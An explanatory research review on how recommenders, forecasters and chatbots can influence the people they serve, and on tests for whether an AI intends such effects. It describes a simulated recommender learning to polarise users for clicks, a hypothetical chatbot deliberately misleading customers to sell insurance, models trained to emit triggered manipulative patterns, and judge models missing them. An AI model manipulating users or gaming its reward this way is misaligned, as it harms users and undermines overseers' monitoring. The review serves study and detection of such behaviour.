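*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) includes a diagram of a recommender that learns over many steps. At step *x*, the system receives a record of recent recommendations and clicks, *S*ₓ, and makes a recommendation, *A*ₓ. The record then updates to *S*ₓ₊₁, and the reward *R*ₓ depends on whether the recommendation succeeded.

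That picture leaves out interests that a user's record doesn't capture. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for them, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable θ for these interests. What people read can change their interests, so they also draw an arrow from each recommendation to the next value of θ.

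The diagram now contains two kinds of route to reward. On the route *A*ₓ → *S*ₓ₊₁ → *R*ₓ, the system recommends something and the user clicks on it, which is what the designers want. On the route *A*ₓ → θₓ₊₁ → *S*ₓ₊₂ → *R*ₓ₊₁, the recommendation changes the user's interests, and the changed interests make a later click more likely. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering with users "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by affecting those interests. They say an algorithm "exploits" this tampering if it learns a different strategy from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on interests.

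They then simulated such a recommender. It recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing ones. Each time partisan users received an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

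With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation gave centrists no such reaction, and the recommender just showed them what they already liked. The pattern also held for simulated users who had not appeared in training.

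This strategy can gain more clicks than it loses. Suppose seven opposing articles were enough to take the strong-left user to the ceiling. The recommender would lose about two expected clicks on those seven, because each has a 10% chance of a click instead of 40%. It would then gain 0.35 expected clicks on every left-wing article afterwards, or about five over the second half of the session.

The algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each situation and updates the estimates from experience. Its inputs were counts of recommendations and clicks, and it did not explicitly model the users' opinions. It did represent some actions as leading to more reward later, so it is closer to having an intention than the charity's letter is. But it represented the reward without representing the change in people's politics that led to it.

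Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising reaction into their simulated users, basing it loosely on research about exposure to opposing views on social media, so the simulation doesn't show how easily real people polarise. They also found that a crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending at random for a third of the session and then staying with whichever source had done best. The learner still settled on polarisation every time they retrained it, which they regard as a further reason for concern. The similar rewards also suggest that, at least in this simulation, avoiding polarisation would have reduced engagement only slightly.

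### Incentives that go unused, and influence without them

The recommender's incentive would have had no effect if the recommender had learned badly. Carroll and colleagues, who treat incentives as one of four components of manipulation, list several reasons why a system might not act on an incentive. It might have too little data or capacity, its training might stop early, or it might get stuck with a strategy that no small change improves. The system also needs enough power over people for influencing them to be worthwhile.

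A system can also manipulate people without having an incentive to do so. A network with random weights could, by an extraordinary fluke, produce a perfectly manipulative message before any training. It is much more likely that a model would learn to write like a con artist because its training data included examples of such writing. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice.

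It isn't always clear which case applies. The essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* argues that systems that predict people's behaviour will tend to make people simpler and more predictable, and it cites studies in which recommendation platforms narrowed the range of their recommendations. A commenter replied that most recommenders pick the item most likely to get an immediate click. On this view, the narrowing is accidental, like television's effect on how people produce and consume information, and clickbait may even make people less predictable.

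The essay's author largely agreed, but added that the answer depends on what one counts as part of the optimiser. A recommender may optimise only for the next click, while the company running it keeps whichever recommender earned the most over the year. The year-long effect on users is then a side effect of the program's optimisation, though the company has an incentive to produce it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

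Forecasting is a good test of how far the idea of unplanned influence reaches, because a forecast doesn't look like an attempt to influence anyone. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts were bound to fail, because people would act on them and change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, retell this history and give two modern examples. If a video site predicts that someone will like a video and so displays it prominently, that person is more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

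In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern. Suppose a public forecast *p* produces an outcome *R*(*p*), with both between 0 and 1. If *R* is continuous, its graph crosses the square from left to right without a break, so it must touch the diagonal where the outcome equals the forecast. A forecast at that point comes true even though everyone has read it.

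Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They write θ for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that the world produces once somebody puts that model to use. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about itself:

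PR(θ) = E[error of θ on data from *D*(θ)].

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on data from *D*(θ), which this model produced. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk once the world had reacted to that model instead. A stable bank model looks right when the bank checks it against its own loan records. But those records come only from borrowers who paid the rates the model led the bank to set, so they don't show what would have happened under another model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing a person hears challenges what they already believe.

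### A forecaster with an audience

Suppose a forecaster publishes, each week, the probability *p* that Friday's concert will sell out. People hurry to buy tickets when they expect a sell-out, so the true probability becomes

*q* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

A concert that the forecast writes off still sells out 20% of the time, and one that it declares certain sells out 80% of the time. The forecaster's penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − *p*)² if the concert sells out and *p*² if it doesn't. The expected error is therefore

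*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q* − 2*pq* + *p*² = 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*².

The forecaster can improve the forecasts by retraining on outcomes, replacing *p* after each season with the proportion of concerts that sold out. Ignoring chance variation, a forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.74, then 0.644, then 0.586. The forecast's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 0.6 each season, so the forecast settles at 0.5. Half the concerts then sell out, exactly as forecast, and the expected error is 0.25.

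Another method is selection. Suppose a thousand towns each have a forecaster that publishes its own fixed number every week, and only the forecasters with the lowest error are kept. By the formula, expected error is highest at *p* = 0.5 and falls on both sides, so the remaining forecasters publish 0 or 1. Their expected error is 0.20, and the true chance of a sell-out is 0.2 in towns where the forecast is 0 and 0.8 where it is 1. Retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5, which has the highest expected error of any forecast.

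This is because the error is the sum of (*p* − *q*)², which measures how wrong the forecast is, and *q*(1 − *q*), which measures how hard the event is to predict.

| Forecast *p* | True probability *q* | Error from being wrong | Error from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.026 | 0.192 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

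A forecaster who always publishes 0 is wrong by 20 percentage points, but works in a town whose concerts have become easier to predict.

Neither retraining nor selection requires any knowledge of people. Retraining uses only the sales records from one town, which don't show what would have happened under a different forecast, so in effect it treats the crowd's behaviour as unaffected by the forecast. Selection does respond to how crowds react, but only through the scores, so a sign with "0%" painted on it could win. A planner that knew *q* = 0.2 + 0.6*p* would work out the error for each forecast and also publish 0 or 1. Its forecast could be the same as the sign's, but only the planner would have an intention in the functional sense.

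Selection favours the sign only because each forecaster's score comes from a town that read that forecaster's forecasts. If the thousand forecasters all predicted concerts in one town, and that town had read a forecast of 0.5, the sign's expected error would be 0.5, twice that of an honest forecast, and selection would remove it.

### How special the example is

The strength of the crowd's reaction in the concert example, 0.6, lies between two thresholds. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for errors that meet certain smoothness conditions, retraining settles whenever the reaction is weaker than the first threshold, which is 1 for the concerts. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) identifies a second threshold at half that value. Between the two, retraining reaches a stable point, but that point can be the one with the highest performative risk. The paper also gives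 cases in which the stable point is worse than the best model by an arbitrarily large amount.

If the crowd reacted less, with *q* = 0.3 + 0.4*p*, the best forecast would be 0.5 and the two methods would agree, but only because the example is symmetrical. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With illustrative values, the chance of heads on one kind of toss is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The stable forecast is then 0.75, which matches the true chance. The forecast with the lowest error is 0.83, although the true chance is then only 0.77. An exaggerated forecast can therefore have the lowest error even when the reaction is weak, and the most extreme forecast can have the lowest error when it is strong.

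Sometimes no forecast can be accurate once people react to it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that outcomes often change abruptly when decision-makers act only once a prediction passes a threshold. If the concert hall adds seats whenever the forecast chance of a sell-out reaches 50%, the actual chance might be 70% when the forecast is below 50% and 30% otherwise. Retraining would then alternate between forecasts of 30% and 70% forever.

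Researchers often look for stable models, even though the people who deploy them usually want the lowest risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that stable models are easier to find and certify. But checking a stable model's accuracy won't reveal that it has influenced anyone. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can actively shape the data while their predictions stay computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no efficient test can tell them apart. The painted sign, by contrast, would fail even the simplest accuracy check, because a fifth of the concerts it predicts won't sell out do sell out.

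### Measuring the power to steer

How much a forecaster or a platform can gain by changing people depends on how far it can move them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

*P* measures how much the firm can change its users' data through a single action. For each action *f* open to the firm, the change is the expected distance between a user's data now and that user's data under *f*, averaged over all users. *P* is the largest of these averages.

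For a video site, the data might be the hours each viewer spends on extremist videos. The definition does not mention what the firm wants or how its software works. In the concert example, a forecaster who starts from 0.5 can move the chance of a sell-out by at most 0.3.

Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, which means fitting the data as they are, from steering, which means changing the data. Moving a forecast from 0.5 to 0 would raise the error from 0.25 to 0.50 if the crowd stayed the same. But the crowd changes in response, which brings the error down to 0.20. They prove that the possible gain from steering is limited by the firm's performative power, so a firm that can barely influence anyone has little to gain from steering instead of learning. In their market model, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power, and competition between two firms offering perfect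 substitutes can reduce that power to zero.

They also note that a firm can steer by running randomised experiments, including A/B tests, as well as by modelling how people react. The shop whose automated test installed a deceptive page was steering in this sense, even if its owner never looked at the page.

Performative power is related to the idea of an unbounded system, but measuring it would not by itself show that a system is bounded. An experiment reveals the effect of the action tested, which gives a lower bound on *P*. A justified upper bound would have to cover every action available to the system, including those nobody has thought of. The definition also considers one action at a single point in time, which the commenter on the essay about value change thought made it a poor fit for systems that alter people over many interactions.

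### The Predict-O-Matic

Before most of these results, Abram Demski told an informal version of the story in "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", in which a forecasting system designed to be as accurate as possible ends up interfering with the world it forecasts. A forum post, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, picks out two of the parable's worries. One is that the system's answers shape events: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." The other is that aiming for accuracy favours a world that is easier to predict, which the parable illustrates with George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face for ever.

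The painted sign is a small example of both problems, although its forecasts aren't quite "self-fulfilling", since they remain wrong. Self-fulfilling prophecies are clearest when any of several forecasts would come true if it were made. If depositors panic whenever they expect a bank run, forecasts of a 5% and a 95% chance of a run might both be accurate. Retraining would settle on whichever was nearer its starting point, so the chance of a run would depend on the earlier forecasts.

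*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) discusses a system whose picture of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions, without the system identifying that object as itself. A planner in that position would lack the self-recognition it needs to choose forecasts for their effects. Selection doesn't need self-recognition, because the painted sign has no picture of the world at all.

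Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, a forecaster who can't affect the event gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed that for every such rule, there is some public reaction to forecasts under which a dishonest forecast scores best.

The algebra behind this is short. Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score for an accurate forecast of *p*. When the forecast changes the probability to *q*(*p*), the expected score is *G*(*p*) + *G*′(*p*)(*q*(*p*) − *p*), and its slope is

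*G*″(*p*)(*q*(*p*) − *p*) + *G*′(*p*)*q*′(*p*).

When the forecast is accurate, *q*(*p*) = *p*, so only the second term is left. Unless that term is zero, the forecaster can do better by moving the forecast slightly up or down.

The same formula suggests a partial repair. If *G*″ is large compared with *G*′, the forecaster loses much more score through inaccuracy than it can gain by steering. With *G*(*p*) = *e*^(15*p*), the best forecast for the concerts is 0.6 and the true probability is 0.56, a gap of four percentage points, compared with 20 under squared error. A steeper curve narrows the gap further, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that rules can be tuned to bring the best forecast very close to an honest one. However, this particular rule penalizes mistakes about unlikely events far less than mistakes about likely ones. The repair also doesn't reduce the forecaster's influence,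 since an honest forecast of a bank run can still cause one.

### Four proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to shorten the system's horizon, but this doesn't always work. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click gains nothing by annoying people for a quarter of a session to get more clicks later, and as Carroll and colleagues observe, no recommender can make someone addicted in a single step. The concert forecaster, however, had the shortest horizon possible, since each forecast was scored on the next concert. Its forecasts could still influence the crowd because people reacted to them before that concert. Short horizons also fail if someone repeatedly chooses among short-horizon systems by their long-run results. David Krueger and colleagues tested this effect in experiments described later in this report.

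A designer can instead penalise the system for changing people, by comparing users with how they would have been without it. Ward and colleagues point out that this gives the system a new incentive to interfere. If its recommendations would lead a user to develop an interest in opera, the system is penalised for that change, so it scores higher if it prevents the interest from forming.

Path-specific objectives are meant to avoid both problems. The designer trains the system on the score it would have earned from a user whose preferences it had not influenced. Everitt and colleagues propose something similar for their recommender, which would earn points for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the path in the diagram from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the score, so the system has no incentive to change or preserve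 people's opinions.

A system trained with a path-specific objective can still change people's preferences by accident. Ward and colleagues concede that such objectives do nothing about echo chambers. The method also requires a causal model of how people's preferences respond to the system, and Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that designers can keep one up to date. If a user becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the system, a system that relies on her old preferences will keep showing her very little political content. To correct the model, the designer has to learn from her recent behaviour, which the system may have influenced.

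Forecasting can do without the causal model by using Grunberg and Modigliani's distinction between public predictions and private ones that can't affect events. The forecaster writes a forecast every week, but a random draw keeps some of them sealed, and only the sealed ones count towards the score, so steering events doesn't improve it. Suppose that concerts sell out 30% of the time when nobody publishes a forecast. The best forecast is then 0.3, but in the weeks when people read it, the chance of a sell-out becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. The published forecast is too low, and it still influences its readers. Many systems can't use this method. For example, nobody can rate a chatbot's explanation without reading it, and a good explanation is supposed to change what the reader believes.

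### What the models assume

Selection works only if scores are accurate enough to distinguish a steering forecaster from an honest one. In the concert example, the honest forecaster has an error of exactly 0.25 every week, while the sign's error is 1 in a fifth of weeks and 0 in the rest. The sign's average advantage of 0.05 would reach twice its standard error (the usual measure of how much an average varies by chance) only after about 250 concerts. With only a few dozen concerts, which forecaster survived would often depend on luck.

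Selection also needs variety among the forecasts. Retraining never produced a forecast of 0, so that forecast was never scored. If all the forecasters started near 0.5 and differed only slightly, the advantage of the better ones would be very hard to detect. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.248, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, and telling them apart by the same standard would take nearly 10,000 concerts. A system that models people's reactions needs fewer trials. Miller and colleagues show this for one class of problems, where a learner needs far fewer observations if it first estimates how the data respond to its forecasts and then optimises than if it only tries settings and compares scores.

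The difference matters most for rare, large events. Selection can't refine a way of causing an event that happens only once, because there is no second round in which to reward it. Selection could still contribute to such an event by strengthening a habit, such as telling people what they want to hear, over millions of small interactions. That habit could then do damage in a situation that training never scored.

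Finally, the models assume that people respond. The 0.6 in the concert example is stipulated, and so is the polarising reaction of the simulated users. If the crowd ignored the forecasts and concerts sold out half the time, a forecast of 0.5 would be stable and optimal, and the painted sign would have twice that forecast's error.

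## How to tell whether a model intends an effect

The painted sign and the planning forecaster published the same number, so nobody could tell them apart by reading their forecasts. They would differ only if the crowd behaved differently. If people stopped reacting to forecasts and half the concerts sold out, the planning forecaster would change its forecast to 50%, while the sign would still read 0%. Several proposed tests for intention in AI systems rely on changing an output's effects in this way.

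### Why test for intention

Carroll and colleagues sort accounts of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives belong to the training setup. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure because asking people whether a chatbot influenced them can prompt them to agree that it did. To measure harm, a researcher has to estimate how the person would have changed without the system and judge whether the difference was for the worse, and people will dispute that judgment.

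Intent is one of the four axes because it could identify the systems that reliably act on an incentive. During training, a reinforcement learner tries out actions to learn how much reward each one brings. If it tries one that happens to be covert, harmful and well rewarded, the action satisfies the other three axes, even though the learner found it by chance and may never repeat it. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts this as manipulation is somewhat too lax.

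But a system can reliably produce an effect without intending it. Without any plan, the charity's fundraising letter exploited guilt every month, and a chatbot can repeat a rewarded phrase a million times. A definition of intention has to capture what a plan adds to reliability.

### Two chatbots with the same sales line

Imagine a shop that sells a sturdy phone, offers insurance for it, and tries out two chatbots, one habitual and one planning. When a customer asks whether the insurance is worth having, both reply that most people regret going without it. The habitual chatbot learned this line from sales scripts in its training data and produces it whenever insurance comes up. The planning chatbot chooses the line because it predicts that the customer will then think the phone is fragile, which will make them more likely to buy the insurance.

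Suppose each chatbot scores 1 for a sale and 0.1 for a plain, accurate answer. Customers who think the phone is fragile buy the insurance 60% of the time, and everyone else buys it 20% of the time. If the sales line always produces that belief and a plain answer never does, the sales line averages 0.6 and the plain answer averages 0.3.

### Holding the effect fixed

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. The full definition uses the agent's beliefs about what causes what and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it.

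Suppose the agent did *a*. Take another action, *a*′, and a set of variables, *O*. Now imagine the agent doing *a*′ while the variables in *O* keep the values that *a* would have given them. The agent intended to affect *O* if some alternative *a*′ would then have been at least as good as *a*,

E[*U* after *a*] ≤ E[*U* after *a*′, with *O* as *a* would have made it],

and if fixing only some of the variables in *O* would not have been enough.

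If the customer would think the phone is fragile whatever the planning chatbot wrote, a plain answer would score 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. This beats the sales line's 0.6, so the chatbot would no longer have a reason to use the line. It therefore intended to affect the customer's belief. If the line also happens to make conversations longer, holding their length fixed leaves the plain answer at 0.3, still below 0.6, so the extra length is a side effect.

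The definition uses a set of variables because an agent can have more than one sufficient reason to act. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people, and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant it if one death were guaranteed, so the analysis has to treat both as guaranteed. To intend a particular result, the agent must also think it possible and like it at least as much as the other possible results. A surgeon whose cancer patient dies during a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

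Whether an effect counts as intended depends partly on which alternative the analyst compares the action with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intended both effects. If the alternative is a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead, he intended only to impress his girlfriend. The analyst's choice of variables also matters. If the analyst's model of the phone shop links the message directly to the sale, it includes no belief that the chatbot could have intended to influence. Carroll and colleagues add that a system may use different concepts from people, so that its planning would not be recognisable as planning to change someone's mind.

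The definition also assumes that the agent weighs outcomes. An auditor who assumed this about the habitual chatbot and applied the formula with the same numbers would wrongly attribute the same intention to it. To avoid this mistake, the auditor has to know the system's actual aims and its picture of the world, which is usually implicit in a language model and hard to get at.

### Foresight in criminal law

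*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law, where courts have long had to decide what someone intended. Someone directly intends a result if they aim at it, even if it is unlikely. An assassin who hits a target from an almost impossible distance still intended the killing. People also intend the means they use to reach a further end. In a 1960 English case, a man who bribed a mayor was guilty because he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his ultimate purpose was to expose corruption.

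As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, Ashton's most basic definition has four conditions. The system must have had alternative actions, be able to observe when the result occurs, foresee that its action causes the result, and benefit from the result. The habitual chatbot lacks the foresight but could meet the other three conditions, because it could have produced other words, the shop may show it whether the customer bought, and a sale raises its score.

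Courts have to infer what people foresaw from what they said and did. Ashton observes that an algorithm can be easier to examine, because an investigator with access to it can check what it predicted. But some algorithms, such as the recommender that polarised Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users, estimate only rewards, so they make no predictions about their effects on users that an investigator could check.

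The law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects. Someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money doesn't aim to kill the passengers but knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. A chatbot might likewise aim only to please a customer while predicting that its flattery will leave the customer with a false belief. That would be oblique intent to mislead, but it wouldn't meet the functional definition of intention, which requires the system to choose the output because of the effect. Ashton expects algorithms to cause more harm as a side effect than as an aim, so a search for direct intent alone could miss much of the harm.

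### Changing the effect

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes. The planning chatbot is an agent in this sense, because it would stop using the sales line if the line no longer worked.

The habitual chatbot is harder to classify. It would keep using the useless line within a conversation, but the line would eventually disappear if the shop retrained the chatbot on sales every month. Similarly, the charity's letter never adapts, but the process that selects letters does. The test therefore has to specify whether retraining is allowed after the change, because if it is, the test detects selection as well as planning.

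*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' method needs extra variables describing how each part of the situation works, and that whether it finds an agent can depend on whether the modeller includes them. The method also assumes that some variables represent the agent's utility, and it gives a yes-or-no answer where a measure of degree might be more suitable.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner but defines intentions to cause particular outcomes in particular circumstances. In the central case, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money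 anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

Ward and colleagues restrict intention to outcomes that the system believes it can affect, which avoids an odd result of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose a recommender earns points for viewing time, and it earns the most when users fall asleep with the app running, which it can't make them do. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender would intend viewing only in the cases where users fall asleep, because those are the best possible outcomes. Ward and colleagues also show that an intention, like an instrumental control incentive, requires a path in a causal diagram from the decision through the outcome to the score. The incentive concerns what the best strategies could gain, whereas the intention is the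 reason for a particular choice.

The behavioural version of the definition does not use the system's beliefs or utility. A researcher changes the real situation so that the outcome is guaranteed whatever the system does, then checks whether the system's behaviour changes. This test provably gives the same answer as the belief-based definition if the system would act optimally under every such change to the situation and would switch actions only for a strictly better score.

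| Account | What a researcher checks | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Whether another action would be as good with the effect held fixed | The system's beliefs about causes, its utility function and its alternatives |
| Ashton | Whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited | Evidence of what the system predicted and valued |
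| Kenton and colleagues | Whether the policy would change if actions had different effects | A causal model of the situation and a way to alter those effects |
| Ward and colleagues, behavioural version | Whether behaviour changes when someone guarantees the outcome | Control over the situation, and grounds for thinking that the system sees it as the researcher does |

### Trials on a game player and on GPT-4

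The behavioural test works well on a video game called CoinRun. Researchers trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin did not fully explain its behaviour. A second program, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin moved, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

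They also tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user medical attention.

In another trial, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana. When the user mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 kept steering towards bananas. This is a useful control because it shows that naming just any fruit didn't end the hints. But the goal came from a person's instruction, and GPT-4 might have done the rest by copying patterns from its training text, where people playing guessing games would also stop after winning.

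In one trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the recipe until the user named it, or the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. Testing language models through their prompts has this weakness in general, because a sentence that changes the situation also changes the text from which the model continues.

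### Separating the two chatbots

One change the phone shop could try is to tell the chatbots that the reply will go straight into an archive and nobody will read it. A sales line then can't affect anyone's beliefs, so it scores 0.2 and the plain answer scores 0.3. The planning chatbot switches to the plain answer, while the habitual chatbot still produces its sales line.

Next, the shop could install a filter that deletes any sentence about regret. The planning chatbot still gains from making the phone seem fragile, so it looks for another way to do that, perhaps a story about a cracked screen. The filter also removes the habitual chatbot's usual line, but that chatbot may then produce the next most common line from sales scripts, which makes this test less decisive. The shop would have to check whether the replacement suits this particular customer, and whether it disappears when nobody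 will read the reply.

The most revealing change is to reverse the effect of the chatbot's statements. Suppose the shop tells the chatbot that this customer believes the opposite of whatever a salesperson says. An accurate statement that the phone rarely breaks will convince the customer that it is fragile, and scores 0.7, so the planning chatbot tells the truth in order to mislead. A chatbot that only copies habits from sales scripts is unlikely to do this, because few scripts deal with such a customer.

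Each change needs a control, as the C-4 case shows. If the chatbot drops its line when told that nobody will read the reply, the shop should also tell it that the customer will read the reply on a tablet. If the two statements change the output equally often, the wording is probably responsible. The shop should repeat each trial many times, because a chatbot's replies vary.

If the shop tells the chatbot that the customer won't read its reply, and the chatbot writes the same reply anyway, it might still be planning. It may not believe the shop, or it may be planning for a different audience. For example, a chatbot that chooses its words to please whoever rates the conversation would write the same reply whether or not the customer will read it, but might change the reply if nobody were going to rate it.

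### Looking inside

Behaviour can't show directly whether a system represents the effect of its words, because a system with a long enough list of habits would pass any finite set of tests without representing that effect. Carroll and colleagues point to research on models' internal workings. Jaderberg and colleagues found patterns of activity in game-playing programs that corresponded to facts about the game, such as the status of a flag. Li and colleagues found evidence that a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game had learned to represent the state of the board. Some evidence also suggests that language models represent the hidden states of the people who wrote their training text, though other researchers dispute it.

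Such findings make it plausible that a chatbot could represent what a user believes, but they don't show that it intends to change those beliefs. A model might represent the user's beliefs and still choose its words out of habit. To show that the model chose a reply for its effect, a researcher would have to find where the model represents what the user will believe after reading the reply, alter that representation and see whether the model chooses a different reply.

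### Scores and labels from 2026

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test for regulators and developers. Evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions without a prompt), temporal commitment and coherence. The average score places the system at one of five levels, the highest of which starts at 3.6. The paper describes types of evaluation task but reports no results. Its only worked example is a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant that scores about 3.0.

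The average measures how autonomous a system is overall, not whether it intends a particular effect. The planning chatbot might score 4 for purpose, 4 for foresight and 3 for coherence, but 0 for volition and commitment because it only answers single questions. Its average of 2.2 would put it on the middle level. A program that tidied an archive for months on its own initiative could reach the top level without changing anyone's beliefs. The score could still serve its main purpose, which is to help people decide how closely to supervise a system.

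*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) looks for "hidden intentions", defined as covert, goal-directed patterns in a model's outputs. It lists ten categories, including strategic vagueness, false authority, commercial manipulation and emotional manipulation. The researchers put five prompts per category to three publicly available models, and every model produced at least one example. Grok 3, for instance, mocked a user who felt fat and had ordered a family-size pizza. The paper lists bypassing rational scrutiny as the goal of emotional manipulation, but the study did not test whether Grok 3 had that goal. A model copying insults from the internet could have written the same reply.

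They then built a test set with known answers. They set up two small models to produce each pattern whenever a trigger, such as a particular topic, came up, and collected responses to 4,000 prompts, half of them with the pattern. Other language models judged the responses. When told which pattern to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of responses without it. When not told, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. OpenAI's o3, a model built for longer reasoning, missed 22% when told and 52% when not. The newer GPT-5.4, when not told, wrongly flagged fewer responses than GPT-4.1 but missed 27% of cases.

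These error rates matter more when manipulation is rare. If one reply in a hundred contained the pattern, about 92% of the replies GPT-4.1 flagged would be false positives, even when it was told what to look for. The test set was also easier than real use because every example was overt and contained in a single reply.

In the test set, only the researchers' intention is certain, because they told the models what to do. Of the four sources, the test set isolates instruction. The detection results are still relevant to planning, because if a judge often misses a pattern that someone planted openly, reading replies one at a time is unlikely to reveal a plan.

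### Whether to speak of intentions at all

Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that current systems have no intentions of their own. Developers set the systems' goals, and any unpredictability comes from random settings that the developers also chose. Strategic manipulation would require motivation and a model of the other person's mind, and Rehak denies that a language model has either. He thinks complaints about false or misleading output should go to the companies that run the systems.

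He may well be right about responsibility, but where a goal comes from doesn't determine whether a system plans for it. A salesman on commission gets his goal from his employer and can still deliberately mislead a customer. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) distinguish autonomy in choosing means from autonomy in choosing ends. Their "functional agency" requires only autonomy in choosing means, and so does intention in the functional sense.

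Rehak's claim that these systems have no model of other minds is more important, and it is a factual claim. Miehling and colleagues partly support him, because they rate language models' grasp of outcomes as merely associative, meaning that a model has learned correlations between prompts and responses but doesn't represent what its own actions would cause. An associative model could learn that talk of regret and insurance sales occur together in text, but to plan, it would need to represent what would happen if it talked about regret to a particular customer.

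Ward and colleagues are more willing to credit GPT-4 with a causal model. They rely on Richens and Everitt's result that a system that acts almost optimally across many changes in its situation must encode an approximate causal model of that situation. They argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough for this result to apply approximately, but concede that it's unclear how far language models meet its condition. Miehling and colleagues assign their rating without measuring anything. Experiments like the one with the phone shop could settle the disagreement, especially if they used situations that the training text is unlikely to contain.

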